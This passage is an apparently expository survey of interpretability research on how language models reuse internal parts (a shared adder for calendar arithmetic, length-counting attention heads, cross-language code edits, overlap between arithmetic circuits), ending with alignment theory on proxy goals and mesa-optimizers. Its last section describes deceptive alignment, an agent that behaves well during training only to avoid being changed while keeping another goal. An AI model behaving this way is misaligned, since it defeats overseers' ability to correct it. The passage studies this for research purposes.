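### One adder for months, weekdays and hours

Language models represent the months in a circle, with December next to January. To find the month six months after August, a model could move six steps around this circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B does something else. It adds two ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a month:

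1. Attention brings information about "six" to the last position in the question by layer 15. Information about August arrives by layer 18.
2. August is the eighth month, and the feed-forward block in layer 18 computes 6 + 8 = 14.
3. Later layers convert 14 into February. The circle of months does not appear reliably at this position until layers 22 to 25.

The main evidence comes from patching in both directions. For each task, Feucht and colleagues found a small set of directions in the model's activity that encoded the result, and copied only that part of the activity between runs. When they copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers comparable month questions correctly. It also worked for weekdays and hours, with at least 40% accuracy in each case.

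In the other direction, the researchers copied the result of the August question into an addition problem, and the model tended to answer "14". Copying from month questions produced the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers such as "114", where the model added an extra 100. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers when copied into an addition problem, so layer 18 had not yet converted the sums into months.

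This mechanism explains a pattern in the model's mistakes. On questions asking for the month up to 24 months after a given one, the model was always right if the answer fell in the same calendar year, but was right only 55% of the time if it fell in a later year. The weak step is converting the sum into a month, since the model often had the right sum even when its final answer was wrong. For example, copying activity from the question about twenty months after October often produced "30", the correct sum. A mechanism that moved around the circle would have no special trouble passing December, so the shared adder may make the model less accurate here than a specialized mechanism would.

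#### How the adder works

The model represents a number *n* as a position on several circles at once. On a circle with period *T*, the coordinates are

(cos(2π*n*/*T*), sin(2π*n*/*T*))

The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a 12-month year or a seven-day week. On the circle with period 10, 4, 14 and 24 share a position because they end in the same digit. The circle with period 20 separates 14 from the other two, and the circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones.

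To add two numbers on a circle, the model has to add their angles, *a* and *b*. The coordinates of the result depend on products, as in

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

Each neuron in Llama's feed-forward blocks computes two values from its input and multiplies them. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that write to the circles, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of them compute one value mainly from the starting month, day or hour and the other mainly from the number to add, which probably lets them combine the two numbers. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points towards the correct position on their circle.

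The table gives the model's accuracy when the researchers ablated these neurons and when they ablated all the other neurons in the same block. The calendar questions involved moving forward by at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that block | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
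| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Accuracy remains well above chance without the 28 neurons, so other components must also help, either by doing some of the addition or by favouring plausible answers. Because all four tasks involve addition, the ablations alone cannot rule out a more general role for these neurons. The patching results make a more general role unlikely, because the copied activity produced specific sums. The adder therefore passes both the overlap test and the transfer test, and is one of the clearest cases of reuse in a trained language model.

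Csordás and colleagues' small networks learned two separate adders and had no easy way to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place. A transformer's attention heads can bring numbers from different parts of a text to the same position, which may make a single adder easier to learn.

The weekday results are less clear. When Feucht and colleagues copied weekday results into addition problems, the answers were four higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5. In another experiment, the results made most sense with Saturday as day 0. Ablations show that the adder matters for weekdays, but the researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers them. They also did not determine how the model converts sums into months, days or hours. The model may have a separate converter for each, in which case a question about months would use a shared part followed by a specialized one.

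### Counting down to a target length

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, instructions such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always produced a sentence of the right length when the target was ten words or fewer.

To find where the model keeps the target length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in that number. In one pair, the targets were 6 and 10 words, and both sentences began with the same five words. The researchers stopped the ten-word sentence after its fifth word and copied activity from the six-word prompt into the ten-word prompt at the token "-word", which follows the number in the instruction. The score for "telescope" as the next word rose sharply. Copying had this effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and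 almost none afterwards, so the model must read the target length from that token no later than layer 18.

Only three attention heads in layer 18 took in a noticeable amount of information from that token. One was most active early in the sentence, one in the middle and one just before the end. Their combined output rose gradually and peaked just before the target length in both short and long sentences.

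An attention head determines how much information to take from an earlier token by comparing a vector from the current position, called a query, with a vector from the earlier token, called a key. In these heads, the query represents the length of the text so far and the key represents the target length. As these lengths change, both vectors move along similar curves. In two of the heads, they match best when the current position is close to the target. The third head responds earlier, so information about the approaching end is available to the model sooner.

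The model can also infer an unstated target length. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote prompts containing two random strings of the same length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. The model predicted that the third string would be about as long as the others. They then replaced the activity at the first two strings' closing marks with activity from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters, and the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The keys for random strings, DNA sequences and word counts were also similar, apart from a conversion factor between the units.

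#### Searching ordinary text for other uses

Merullo and colleagues chose their second task because its strategy looked similar to the first. Dunefsky and colleagues could search more widely because they started from the mechanism. They averaged the layer's attention output at a fixed distance from the end of a sentence and subtracted the average at other positions. They then looked for this pattern in 10,000 excerpts from a large collection of text and in 5,000 chat conversations. It appeared:

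- near the ends of tweets in news articles, where the model would have to recognize a tweet and infer its length limit
- at the ends of SHA-256 hashes, which are always 64 characters long
- near the ends of cells in text tables with aligned columns
- in haiku, lists of coin tosses and numbers rounded to a fixed number of digits

The search is better at finding possible cases of reuse than at testing them. The researchers picked the examples they found most interesting and did not intervene on them. The pattern also came from the layer's total attention output, so heads other than the three could have contributed. The evidence is stronger for word counts and repeated strings, where patching confirmed that the stored length affects the output. But the researchers copied lengths only between prompts of the same kind. The mechanism probably passes the overlap test. The transfer test would require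 copying a length between different kinds of prompts, for example from a DNA sequence into a request for a sentence.

The curves closely resemble those that Gurnee and colleagues found earlier in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used them to determine when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The resemblance suggests that separate training runs can arrive at the same solution, and makes it less likely that the mechanism is a quirk of one Llama model. It is not an example of reuse, because two separate models cannot share a mechanism the way two tasks within one model can.

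### One function in many programming languages

Models that write code also show a stronger form of transfer. As described earlier, Christensen and colleagues could change what a Haskell program would compute with an edit they had measured only in other languages. They also measured separate edits for the programming language and for the strategy (a loop or recursion), so strategy is another term in the sum they use to describe the model's internal state.

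If the state is such a sum, edits from different prompts should combine. The researchers started with a prompt that named neither a function nor a language. They added a function edit from prompts that never asked for Haskell and a Haskell edit from prompts that never asked for that function. The models usually wrote a working Haskell program for the right function. Adding a strategy edit at the same time was much less reliable.

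The strategy part also depends more on the language than a simple sum implies. When the researchers added a loop edit measured in Haskell to a request for Java, one model wrote a correct Java program in a style closer to Haskell. The same model wrote ordinary Java when asked directly for a loop in Java.

Christensen and colleagues also tested edits that modify a function, for example by doubling its result. They measured each edit on some functions and applied it to another, in a new language and with new wording. The edits produced the right program in 111 of 160 trials in the recurrent model, RWKV-7, and in 48 to 88 of 160 in three transformer-based models, while random edits never produced it. Of RWKV-7's 49 failures, 48 still contained a recognizable attempt at the modification. The models could often apply a modification to a function that had not been used to measure it, although the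 commercial training data may have included similar programs.

Another experiment tested whether a model could learn something from one program and use it in another language. The researchers showed a model a single program, saved the activity left after the model had read it, and copied that activity into a prompt with no example. In each model, when the saved activity was enough to reproduce the function in the first place, it also worked after copying in at least 93% of cases.

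Averaging this activity over several languages sometimes removed the unusual part of a function. One invented function, *kanex*, adds one to every digit of a number and then sums the results. The averaged activity made one model write an ordinary digit sum, while activity from a single language usually made it write the correct function. The model apparently represented the familiar digit sum similarly in all the languages, and the extra step less consistently.

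#### Learning a function in one language

The Python-only fine-tuning mentioned earlier comes closest to the single-change test. For each invented function, the researchers trained models on nine Python examples, made by combining three descriptions with three implementations. The stronger models could then write the function in several other languages, but they pass the test only partially because none transferred every function to all nine other languages. Pythia-6.9B learned the function in Python but could not write it in any other language, including those it already knew.

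Pythia is a useful control because it shows that the method does not produce the expected result in every language model. But Pythia's failure could be due to its limited training on code, so it doesn't establish that Pythia has a separate copy of each function for each language.

The edits succeeded in models that Christensen and colleagues had selected, not in a random sample. They gave 26 models 310 programming tasks and prevented them from looking back at each task's description after reading it. They chose the three models that performed best under this restriction, because those models stored the information where it could be edited, and added RWKV-7 and Pythia. The same edits mostly failed in another model, Mistral-Small-3.2. Rewording the descriptions made the edits less successful, though they still worked in most cases.

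#### A small model with known parts

To test whether ordinary training could produce such a structure, Christensen and colleagues created artificial data from three functions and eight languages. Each function was a rule for generating symbols, and each language determined which tokens could stand for them. In one function, every third symbol was usually the sum of the previous two, with numbers wrapping around after 2. About 80% of the symbols appeared as tokens common to all the languages, and the rest as tokens specific to one.

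Small transformers trained only to predict the next token came close to the lowest possible loss. Combining separate function and language edits nearly always worked in networks with a short attention window. It rarely worked with dense attention, which covers the whole sequence and left little information at the edited locations. After the edits, the networks' estimated confidence in the intended function was 95% with the short window and 33% with dense attention, which is no better than guessing among three functions.

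The short-window result shows that next-token prediction can be enough to produce reusable parts when the data contain them. The data may explain why Howe and Wingate's models, whose vocabularies had no tokens in common, did much worse. In Christensen and colleagues' data, every language mixed many shared tokens with its own, so the network had evidence of how the two kinds were related. Real programming languages also share numbers, symbols and many words.

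### How common reuse is and how it arose

None of these studies measures how often language models reuse their parts. The researchers looked where they expected to find sharing, or chose examples and models that suited their methods. Questions about months, weekdays and hours can all naturally be answered by addition, and the four functions in Christensen and colleagues' main experiments all processed the digits of a number. Merullo and colleagues found little overlap when they looked at tasks that were not obviously similar. To estimate how common reuse is, researchers would have to choose many tasks in advance, decide which ones call for the same operation, and report both separate and shared mechanisms.

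The studies also don't show how the shared parts formed. Llama might have developed its adder for ordinary sums and later learned to use it for calendar questions, or it might have had separate mechanisms for months and numbers that merged during training. Either history could produce the same 28 neurons. None of the studies ran the merging test on a language model.

Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, may strengthen the kind of internal state that the edits rely on. When Christensen and colleagues hid the task description, instruction-trained models wrote correct programs more often than the versions from before that training. But the two groups needed different prompts, and the instruction training probably included more code, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Christensen and colleagues also caution that their artificial data may not explain how similar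 representations arise in large language models.

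## How far reuse extends across formats, tasks and languages

A person who can add 44 and 22 can also add forty-four and twenty-two, but language models are less reliable. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits. The models did much worse with words, and the researchers asked whether the models also used different neurons for words than for digits.

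### The same sums in digits and in words

To find the neurons that matter for a sum such as 44 + 22, de Varda and colleagues compared it with the same sum with its sign flipped, 44 − 22. Patching every neuron in turn would take too long, so they estimated the effect of each patch:

score<sub>*i*</sub> = (*a<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) − *a<sub>i</sub>*(*x*′)) · ∂*M*/∂*a<sub>i</sub>*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the activity of neuron *i*, *x* is the original sum, *x*′ is the flipped one, and *M* measures how strongly the model's output favors its answer to *x* over its answer to *x*′. A neuron scores highly if its activity differs between the two prompts and a small change in that activity shifts *M*. The method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it also works in formats where the model usually fails. For each format, the circuit was the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest average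 scores.

The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of neurons in both circuits by the number in at least one. If two circuits have ten neurons each and share four, they contain 16 different neurons, so the index is 4/16 = 0.25. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no neurons in common. The last column of the table converts the average index into the approximate share of each circuit that also belongs to the digit circuit.

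| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the digit circuit | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Two random circuits of this size would share about 1% of their neurons, so even the Italian circuit overlaps far more than chance predicts. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 in English, 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian result could be due to chance. Some other factor might increase both overlap and accuracy in better models, so comparisons within a single model are more informative.

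For each arithmetic problem written in words, de Varda and colleagues added up the scores of the digit circuit's neurons. In English, 12 of the 13 models were more often correct on problems that engaged the circuit more, as were 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation in English was a moderate 0.38. The relationship also held when the researchers patched the neurons instead of estimating their effect.

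When a model barely used the digit circuit, its answer was almost always wrong, but when it used the circuit heavily, it was more likely to be right and still often failed. We would expect this if adding is one of several necessary steps, since the model must also read the number words and write the answer in the right language. Suppose it reads the numbers correctly 80% of the time and writes the answer correctly 70% of the time. Even with a perfect adder, it would then give the right answer only 56% of the time. Without a working adder, it would rarely be right even when it did the other steps correctly.

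A model's uncertainty about its next token also predicts errors. In English, Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty explained about as much of the variation in correctness as circuit use did (11.9% and 11.0%), but in Spanish it explained much more (20.4% and 5.3%). Circuit use still added some information beyond uncertainty in every language, so it is useful evidence about why a model fails, even though it is not the best single predictor of errors.

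When the researchers chose sums so that Llama-3.1-8B got 80% right in every format, each format's circuit, not only the digit circuit, helped predict accuracy in every other format. This would make sense if the formats all use shared arithmetic mechanisms to different degrees.

### Arithmetic as a collection of small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that about 200 neurons in each of Llama-3-8B's middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to answer arithmetic questions correctly. Most of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, one neuron becomes active on 226 − 68 because the result, 158, lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to the size of one of the numbers, to a pattern of digits or to the remainder after division. Each raises the score of 158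 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule.

A few weak rules can together identify an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 179, another favours those ending in 8, and a third favours those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. Forty-seven such rules, covering 34 ranges, ten final digits and three remainders, could identify any number from 0 to 999. The model's actual rules overlap and only adjust scores, but the example shows how a set of rules can be much more compact than a list of memorized answers.

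Whether this counts as a library depends on which unit is compared to a library function. A single rule is reused in many arithmetic problems, but it is a poor match for a library function because it gives only a hint about the answer and is useful only alongside other rules. Reuse across operations is also limited. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, although a rule about results between 150 and 180 could in principle serve both 226 − 68 and 100 + 58.

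The collection of rules as a whole is a better candidate for a reusable part. A program that calls a sorting function does not depend on how the function sorts. Likewise, a model could use a collection of rules as a single adder if other tasks can supply the numbers and read the result. Llama-3.1-8B does something like this when it uses base-10 addition for months and hours. The main difference from a program's adding function is that the function works on numbers of any length, while the collection may work only on the numbers its rules cover.

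### A common core in symbols, code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether three Llama models use the same rules when a calculation appears as a bare expression, as Python code or as a word problem. They ranked the neurons in the later layers by importance for each format and compared the lists. Overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer and fell as they included more, so less important neurons tended to be specific to a format.

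The researchers then replaced the activity of all the other feed-forward neurons in the later layers with average values. The shared neurons could restore nearly all of the model's normal performance on addition and subtraction. Ablating only the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. The attention heads and earlier layers stayed intact, so the experiment tests only the last part of the calculation, not how the numbers reach it.

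Naganna and colleagues also looked for calculations that a model got right in code or in a word problem but wrong as a bare expression. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one repaired over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying random neurons' activity repaired almost none. However, the successful run had already solved the same problem, and the copied activity came from layers where the answer is forming. The repair shows that the formats represent the answer compatibly, but not that the failed run could have calculated it with those neurons if it had received the numbers properly.

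The shared neurons also had similar, though often not identical, functions in each format. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the shared neurons for addition matched exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The average across the four operations was 30.6%.

#### Reconciling the two results

A compact common core seems hard to reconcile with circuits that share only 13–25% of their neurons. Neither the models nor the type of unit explains the difference, since both studies included Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B and examined feed-forward neurons at the last position of the prompt.

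The choice of problems probably matters most. Naganna and colleagues identified the shared neurons using only problems the models answered correctly, while de Varda and colleagues also included the many problems the models got wrong. If a model tends to succeed when it uses the common neurons, selecting correct answers also selects the cases with the most sharing.

The two studies also differ in the form of the answer. In Naganna and colleagues' experiments, the answer was always a number written as a single token. De Varda and colleagues included a worked example in the same format in each prompt, so a sum in words called for an answer in words. A neuron that raises the score of "158" does little to help the model start writing "one hundred and fifty-eight", even if the model calculates the sum the same way in both formats. Some of the low overlap may therefore come from differences in how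 the answer is written.

The two studies also used different cutoffs. De Varda and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons across the whole network, while Naganna and colleagues selected the same number from each later layer and found that the overlap changed with that number. Nobody has run both procedures on the same problems.

These models most plausibly use the same arithmetic core across formats, but some formats engage it less reliably than others. Their accuracy on multiplication fits this reading. Llama-3.2-1B solved 73.3% of the problems when they appeared in Python code but only 21.0% as bare expressions, so it could evidently do many of the multiplications that it got wrong as bare expressions.

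### Facts that depend on how the question is asked

A shared store of facts would be useful for the same reason as a shared adder. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts, such as the capital of France, through the training of two OLMo models. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true-or-false questions.

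If every format draws on one store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should be available in any other format it has mastered. In symbols,

*E*(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(*E*(*f*, other formats), *E*(*t*))

where *E*(*f*, *t*) is the point in training when the model first reliably retrieves fact *f* in format *t*, *E*(*f*, other formats) is the earliest point at which it does so in any other format, and *E*(*t*) is when it can first retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in format *t*. For example, if a model can name the capital of France after 10,000 steps and learns to handle multiple-choice questions after 30,000, it should be able to pick out Paris by step 30,000.

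The 7-billion-parameter model broke this rule in 47.9% of 1,031 cases and the 32-billion-parameter model in 50.3%, so the larger model was no more consistent.

Some violations can be explained without separate stores. Picking Paris from four options takes less knowledge than producing the name, so a model with one weak memory of the fact might manage only the easier format. The direction of the failures partly supports this explanation. Facts that the model could recognize, for example in multiple-choice questions, appeared on time in other formats in only 3–42% of cases, excluding true-or-false judgements. For facts that it could produce, the figure was 40–90%. Even so, there were many facts that the model could state in one format but not retrieve in another.

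Elhelo and colleagues also searched four models for small groups of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo-2-7B, ablating the groups for countries' official languages reduced accuracy on the target by 29–89%. Accuracy fell by no more than 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format. The search penalized any group that affected other formats, so it was designed to find separate parts and could have missed a shared one. Finding these groups is still evidence against a model in which every format depends only on a single store.

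The most separable groups were those for facts used as the second step of a two-step question. Wang and colleagues' small transformer similarly stored a second copy of such facts in its upper layers. The pattern also resembles the result of the cloned-vocabulary experiment, where models were slow to use what they had learned from one set of tokens when reading another.

The separation between formats mattered less when the model reasoned in writing. In tests on landmarks with Gemma-2-9B, ablating a format's own group reduced accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly and by 12–30% when it reasoned first. Ablating the most damaging group from another format reduced accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% with reasoning. The model apparently retrieved the fact through several formats when it reasoned. An edit that removes or corrects a fact for direct questions may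 therefore leave other versions of it in place.

### Separate circuits for different work

Low overlap between two tasks' circuits is evidence of duplication only if the tasks need the same computation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (October 2026) found largely separate circuits for arithmetic and language in five models. Making a verb agree with its subject doesn't require addition, so this separation is no more wasteful than a program having separate functions for sorting a list and drawing a circle.

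The study's more useful comparisons vary the wording and the task independently. The model used similar circuits to calculate 2 × 1 + 3 and "two times one plus three", although the inputs shared few tokens. When it had to spell out an expression in words instead of calculating it, it used different circuits for the same input. Circuit similarity therefore depended more on the task than on the input tokens. The circuits for digits and words were more similar than de Varda and colleagues' results might suggest, but the example sums use small numbers and the words were only in English. Llama-3.1-8B solved 96.0% of the sums in digits and 85.2% in words, so there was much less failure to explain.

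One pair of tasks is harder to classify. In 6 + 2 × 5, the model had to identify 2 × 5 as the part to calculate first. In "many students study", it had to find the main word of the innermost phrase, "students". Both tasks could be described as finding a group nested inside a larger structure, but the circuit for one could not do the other. This could be duplication, or the tasks could equally need different information, because one depends on the order of operations and the other on grammar.

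Even the arithmetic circuit could not fully handle the question of which part to calculate first, which a person would normally need to know to get the right answer. The model may instead combine rules that apply to the whole expression, as Nikankin and colleagues' account would suggest. Researchers who assume that a model solves problems the way people do can therefore misjudge which tasks share a step.

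Arithmetic does seem to have some components of its own. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared pairs of tasks and ablated only the components in one task's circuit that the other's lacked. For addition, this removed 95% of accuracy on addition itself and 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the supposedly exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

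### How the method changes the overlap

Two circuits for the same task can have almost no connections in common. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that could complete the sentences about John and Mary. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for using the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Each circuit chose the right name every time. If the circuits had come from two different tasks, a researcher might have concluded that the model shared almost nothing between those tasks.

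Deleting either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the names. This happened even though the remaining network still contained more than 90% of the other circuit. A set of connections that works on its own may fail when the rest of the network is active.

Circuits can differ even without a deliberate penalty. Makou and colleagues repeated their search on the same kind of input and got different connections each time, probably because small differences in the data determine which of several interchangeable connections the search keeps. They suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Repeated runs also provide a baseline, since low overlap between two tasks is little evidence that they use different circuits if two searches on one task overlap just as little.

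The size of the unit has a large effect on this baseline. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 88.6% of the circuit for a single example. For individual neurons, the figure was 3.9%. The study's two methods also gave very different results. Their average overlap on the same task was 0.23, compared with 0.56 when one method was applied to different tasks.

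A cutoff that keeps too many connections can also make tasks appear to share parts. In the study of language and arithmetic, a circuit for spelling out expressions could also do some arithmetic when its size was fixed at 2.5% of the connections. The effect weakened when the researchers used the smallest circuit that reproduced 85% of the model's performance, which suggests that the larger circuit included connections that spelling didn't need.

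A single circuit may also contain two mechanisms. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. The addition circuit was useless for the box questions, and the box circuit was nearly useless for addition. Yet a search on the mixture returned one circuit that did well on both, and 98% of its connections came from at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task could mistake this circuit for a shared mechanism.

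Rai and colleagues also compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as questions about the first and the eighth object in a list. They recorded whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other:

| Result | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits work on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one does | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither does | 7 | 0.45 |

The first two results have different implications, but overlap barely distinguishes them. When only one circuit transfers, it may contain everything the other variant needs plus something extra, or the two mechanisms may partly differ.

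Reuse can also depend on details that seem minor. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* selected attention heads in Pythia-410M that responded to how often two symbols appeared. Some of these heads had much the same effect when the symbols came in a different order, while intervening on others made the match worse than not intervening. Yet ablating eight heads chosen using only symbols reduced accuracy on the ordinary-language version by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

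Arithmetic was one of the more consistent tasks in Rai and colleagues' experiments. Of five pairs of addition variants, three transferred in both directions and two in only one. This is a small sample from one model, but the result agrees with the evidence that different kinds of sums share core parts.

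## What reuse predicts about learned goals

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same adder for sums, months and hours. An agent might similarly reuse a part when it learns what to pursue. If it can already recognize red objects, training may only have to connect that ability to its steering to make it seek them.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things earn the same reward in these mazes. They would pursue different objects in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

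The argument from reusable parts to goals has four steps:

1. Training corrects an agent's behaviour only on the training data.
2. Several goals produce the same behaviour on those data.
3. Training favours goals that are cheap to express in parts the network already has.
4. The existing parts therefore influence which of these goals the agent learns, and so what it does in new situations.

Several goals can fit the same data, even when the data contain a clue about which goal is right. In another of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the light rather than the button. But an agent that values button presses and one that values light both press the button as often as they can, and training selects agents by their behavior.

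The third step is a conjecture, and most of the disagreement concerns it.

### A worked example in bits

Suppose a network has 1,024 parts that are equally likely to appear in a goal (the numbers in this example are invented). Naming one part takes 10 bits, because 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The goal "reach red things" uses one part, so specifying it takes 10 bits. The network has no single part for doors, so specifying "reach doors" requires combining "tall", "rectangular" and "hinged", which takes 30 bits.

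If every training maze has a red door, the proxy goal takes 20 fewer bits to store than the intended goal. If some mazes separate the two goals, for instance with a blue door, a network that keeps the proxy has to store each of those mazes as a 5-bit exception to behave correctly.

| Mazes that separate the goals | Red things, plus exceptions | Doors, from three parts | Doors, if the network already has a door part |
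|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits | 30 bits | 10 bits |
| 1 | 15 bits | 30 bits | 10 bits |
| 4 | 30 bits | 30 bits | 10 bits |
| 5 | 35 bits | 30 bits | 10 bits |

The totals tie at four mazes, and the intended goal has the lower total from the fifth on. For a learner that halves a goal's probability for every extra bit, the proxy starts out about a million times as probable as the intended goal, and each separating maze divides that ratio by 32.

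The last column shows that a network that already has a door part needs only one separating maze to prefer doors. The part's definition still has to name the same three properties. But if the network also uses the part to predict what lies behind doors or to describe rooms, the complexity of that definition is shared across these uses and the goal.

The example also assumes that the exceptions have nothing in common. If blue doors appeared only in mazes with stone walls, the network could add one rule, "in stone mazes, reach blue things". This rule names two more parts and brings the total to 30 bits, however many stone mazes the training data contain. The intended goal would then never become shorter to describe than the patched proxy. Varied exceptions are therefore better evidence against a proxy than many similar ones.

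### Learned optimizers and goals that point to a model

Hubinger and colleagues study networks that are themselves optimizers, which they define as systems that search through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. The objective used in training, such as the reward for reaching doors, is the base objective.

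Two arguments that networks will learn to search also bear on reuse. The first is that a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a strong preference for short programs might produce a general maze-solver even from a single training maze. The second is that a network that predicts people well may need a model of how people plan, which it could then use to make its own plans.

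Their reasons for expecting proxy objectives are closer to counting description length in bits. Many more objectives fit the training data than match the intended objective everywhere, so some proxies are likely to be shorter to describe than the intended one. For example, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes. Caring about that directly would have required a built-in model of DNA and reproduction, which early humans could not have worked out from their senses. Goals about food and pain need much less description because they relate directly to what people sense.

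Hubinger and colleagues also use an objective's length in bits to model how hard it is to reach. They conclude that ruling out every easier objective becomes exponentially harder as the intended one grows more complex. In the invented example, 1,049,600 goals have only one or two parts, and each additional part in the intended goal would multiply the number of shorter rivals by about a thousand. But the number of training cases need not grow that fast, because one maze can rule out many goals. If each maze ruled out half of the remaining rivals, about 20 mazes would be enough.

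A complicated objective can also take few extra bits to specify if the network already has a model of it, because the mesa-objective can "point to" that model, much as a program calls a library function. Hubinger and colleagues call this corrigible alignment, in contrast to internal alignment, in which training writes the whole base objective into the mesa-objective. If spelling out an objective took 200 bits and pointing to a model of it took 10, a preference for brevity would favour pointing.

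An agent could also use the same model to work out what training rewards, and behave well only to avoid being changed while it keeps another goal for later. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Deceptive alignment has the same advantage in length, because this agent does not need to store the base objective as its own goal either. We therefore cannot predict from brevity alone whether an agent will adopt an objective it can represent or merely take account of it.

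### Values built from concepts already present

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a person finds a friend's smile rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time this produces a shard that affects decisions when friends are involved.

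In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner applies the idea to an AI meant to seek diamonds. The AI first learns to predict data and to imitate people, who act on their own concept of a diamond, so it probably has such a concept before it receives any reward. Imitation then leads it towards diamonds it can see, and it receives a reward as it approaches. Turner hopes the reward strengthens decisions based on the diamond concept.

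Like the argument from brevity, this account gives a large role to concepts the network already has, but it doesn't assume that the network finds the simplest goal. In this account, reward strengthens the concepts that were active and affected the action when the reward came. If the AI was also representing "glittering things" or "whatever people call a diamond", reward could strengthen those concepts too, and the AI might end up with several partial values that favour different actions in different contexts.

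### One search with many targets

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposes a way to use reusable parts for alignment. He assumes that an advanced AI will contain a general search process and that its internal concepts will broadly match human ones. Researchers would find the search process and the concept they want the AI to pursue, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. In programming terms, the goal would be an argument to a planning function, so changing it would take about as much work as naming a different part.

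To support the assumption about search, Wentworth points out that people can take on very different tasks. A colleague's job included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The colleague evidently had some planning ability that worked for whatever goal came up in the job.

Commenters objected that efficient search depends on shortcuts that suit one goal. The chess program Stockfish owes much of its speed to rules for judging whether a move is likely to win, and these would be of little use for a different objective. A network under pressure to be efficient might therefore build its goal into the whole search, so that the goal could not be changed in any single place.

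Wentworth replied that a system can generate many shortcuts automatically, and that these often depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, if we ignore the walls of a maze, the straight-line distance between any two points gives a rough estimate of the journey between them. This is a good answer for mazes, but it is less convincing for problems like chess, where the best shortcuts depend closely on what counts as winning. The proposal also leaves open which target to choose, and Wentworth doesn't consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

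### The dispute over counting and simplicity

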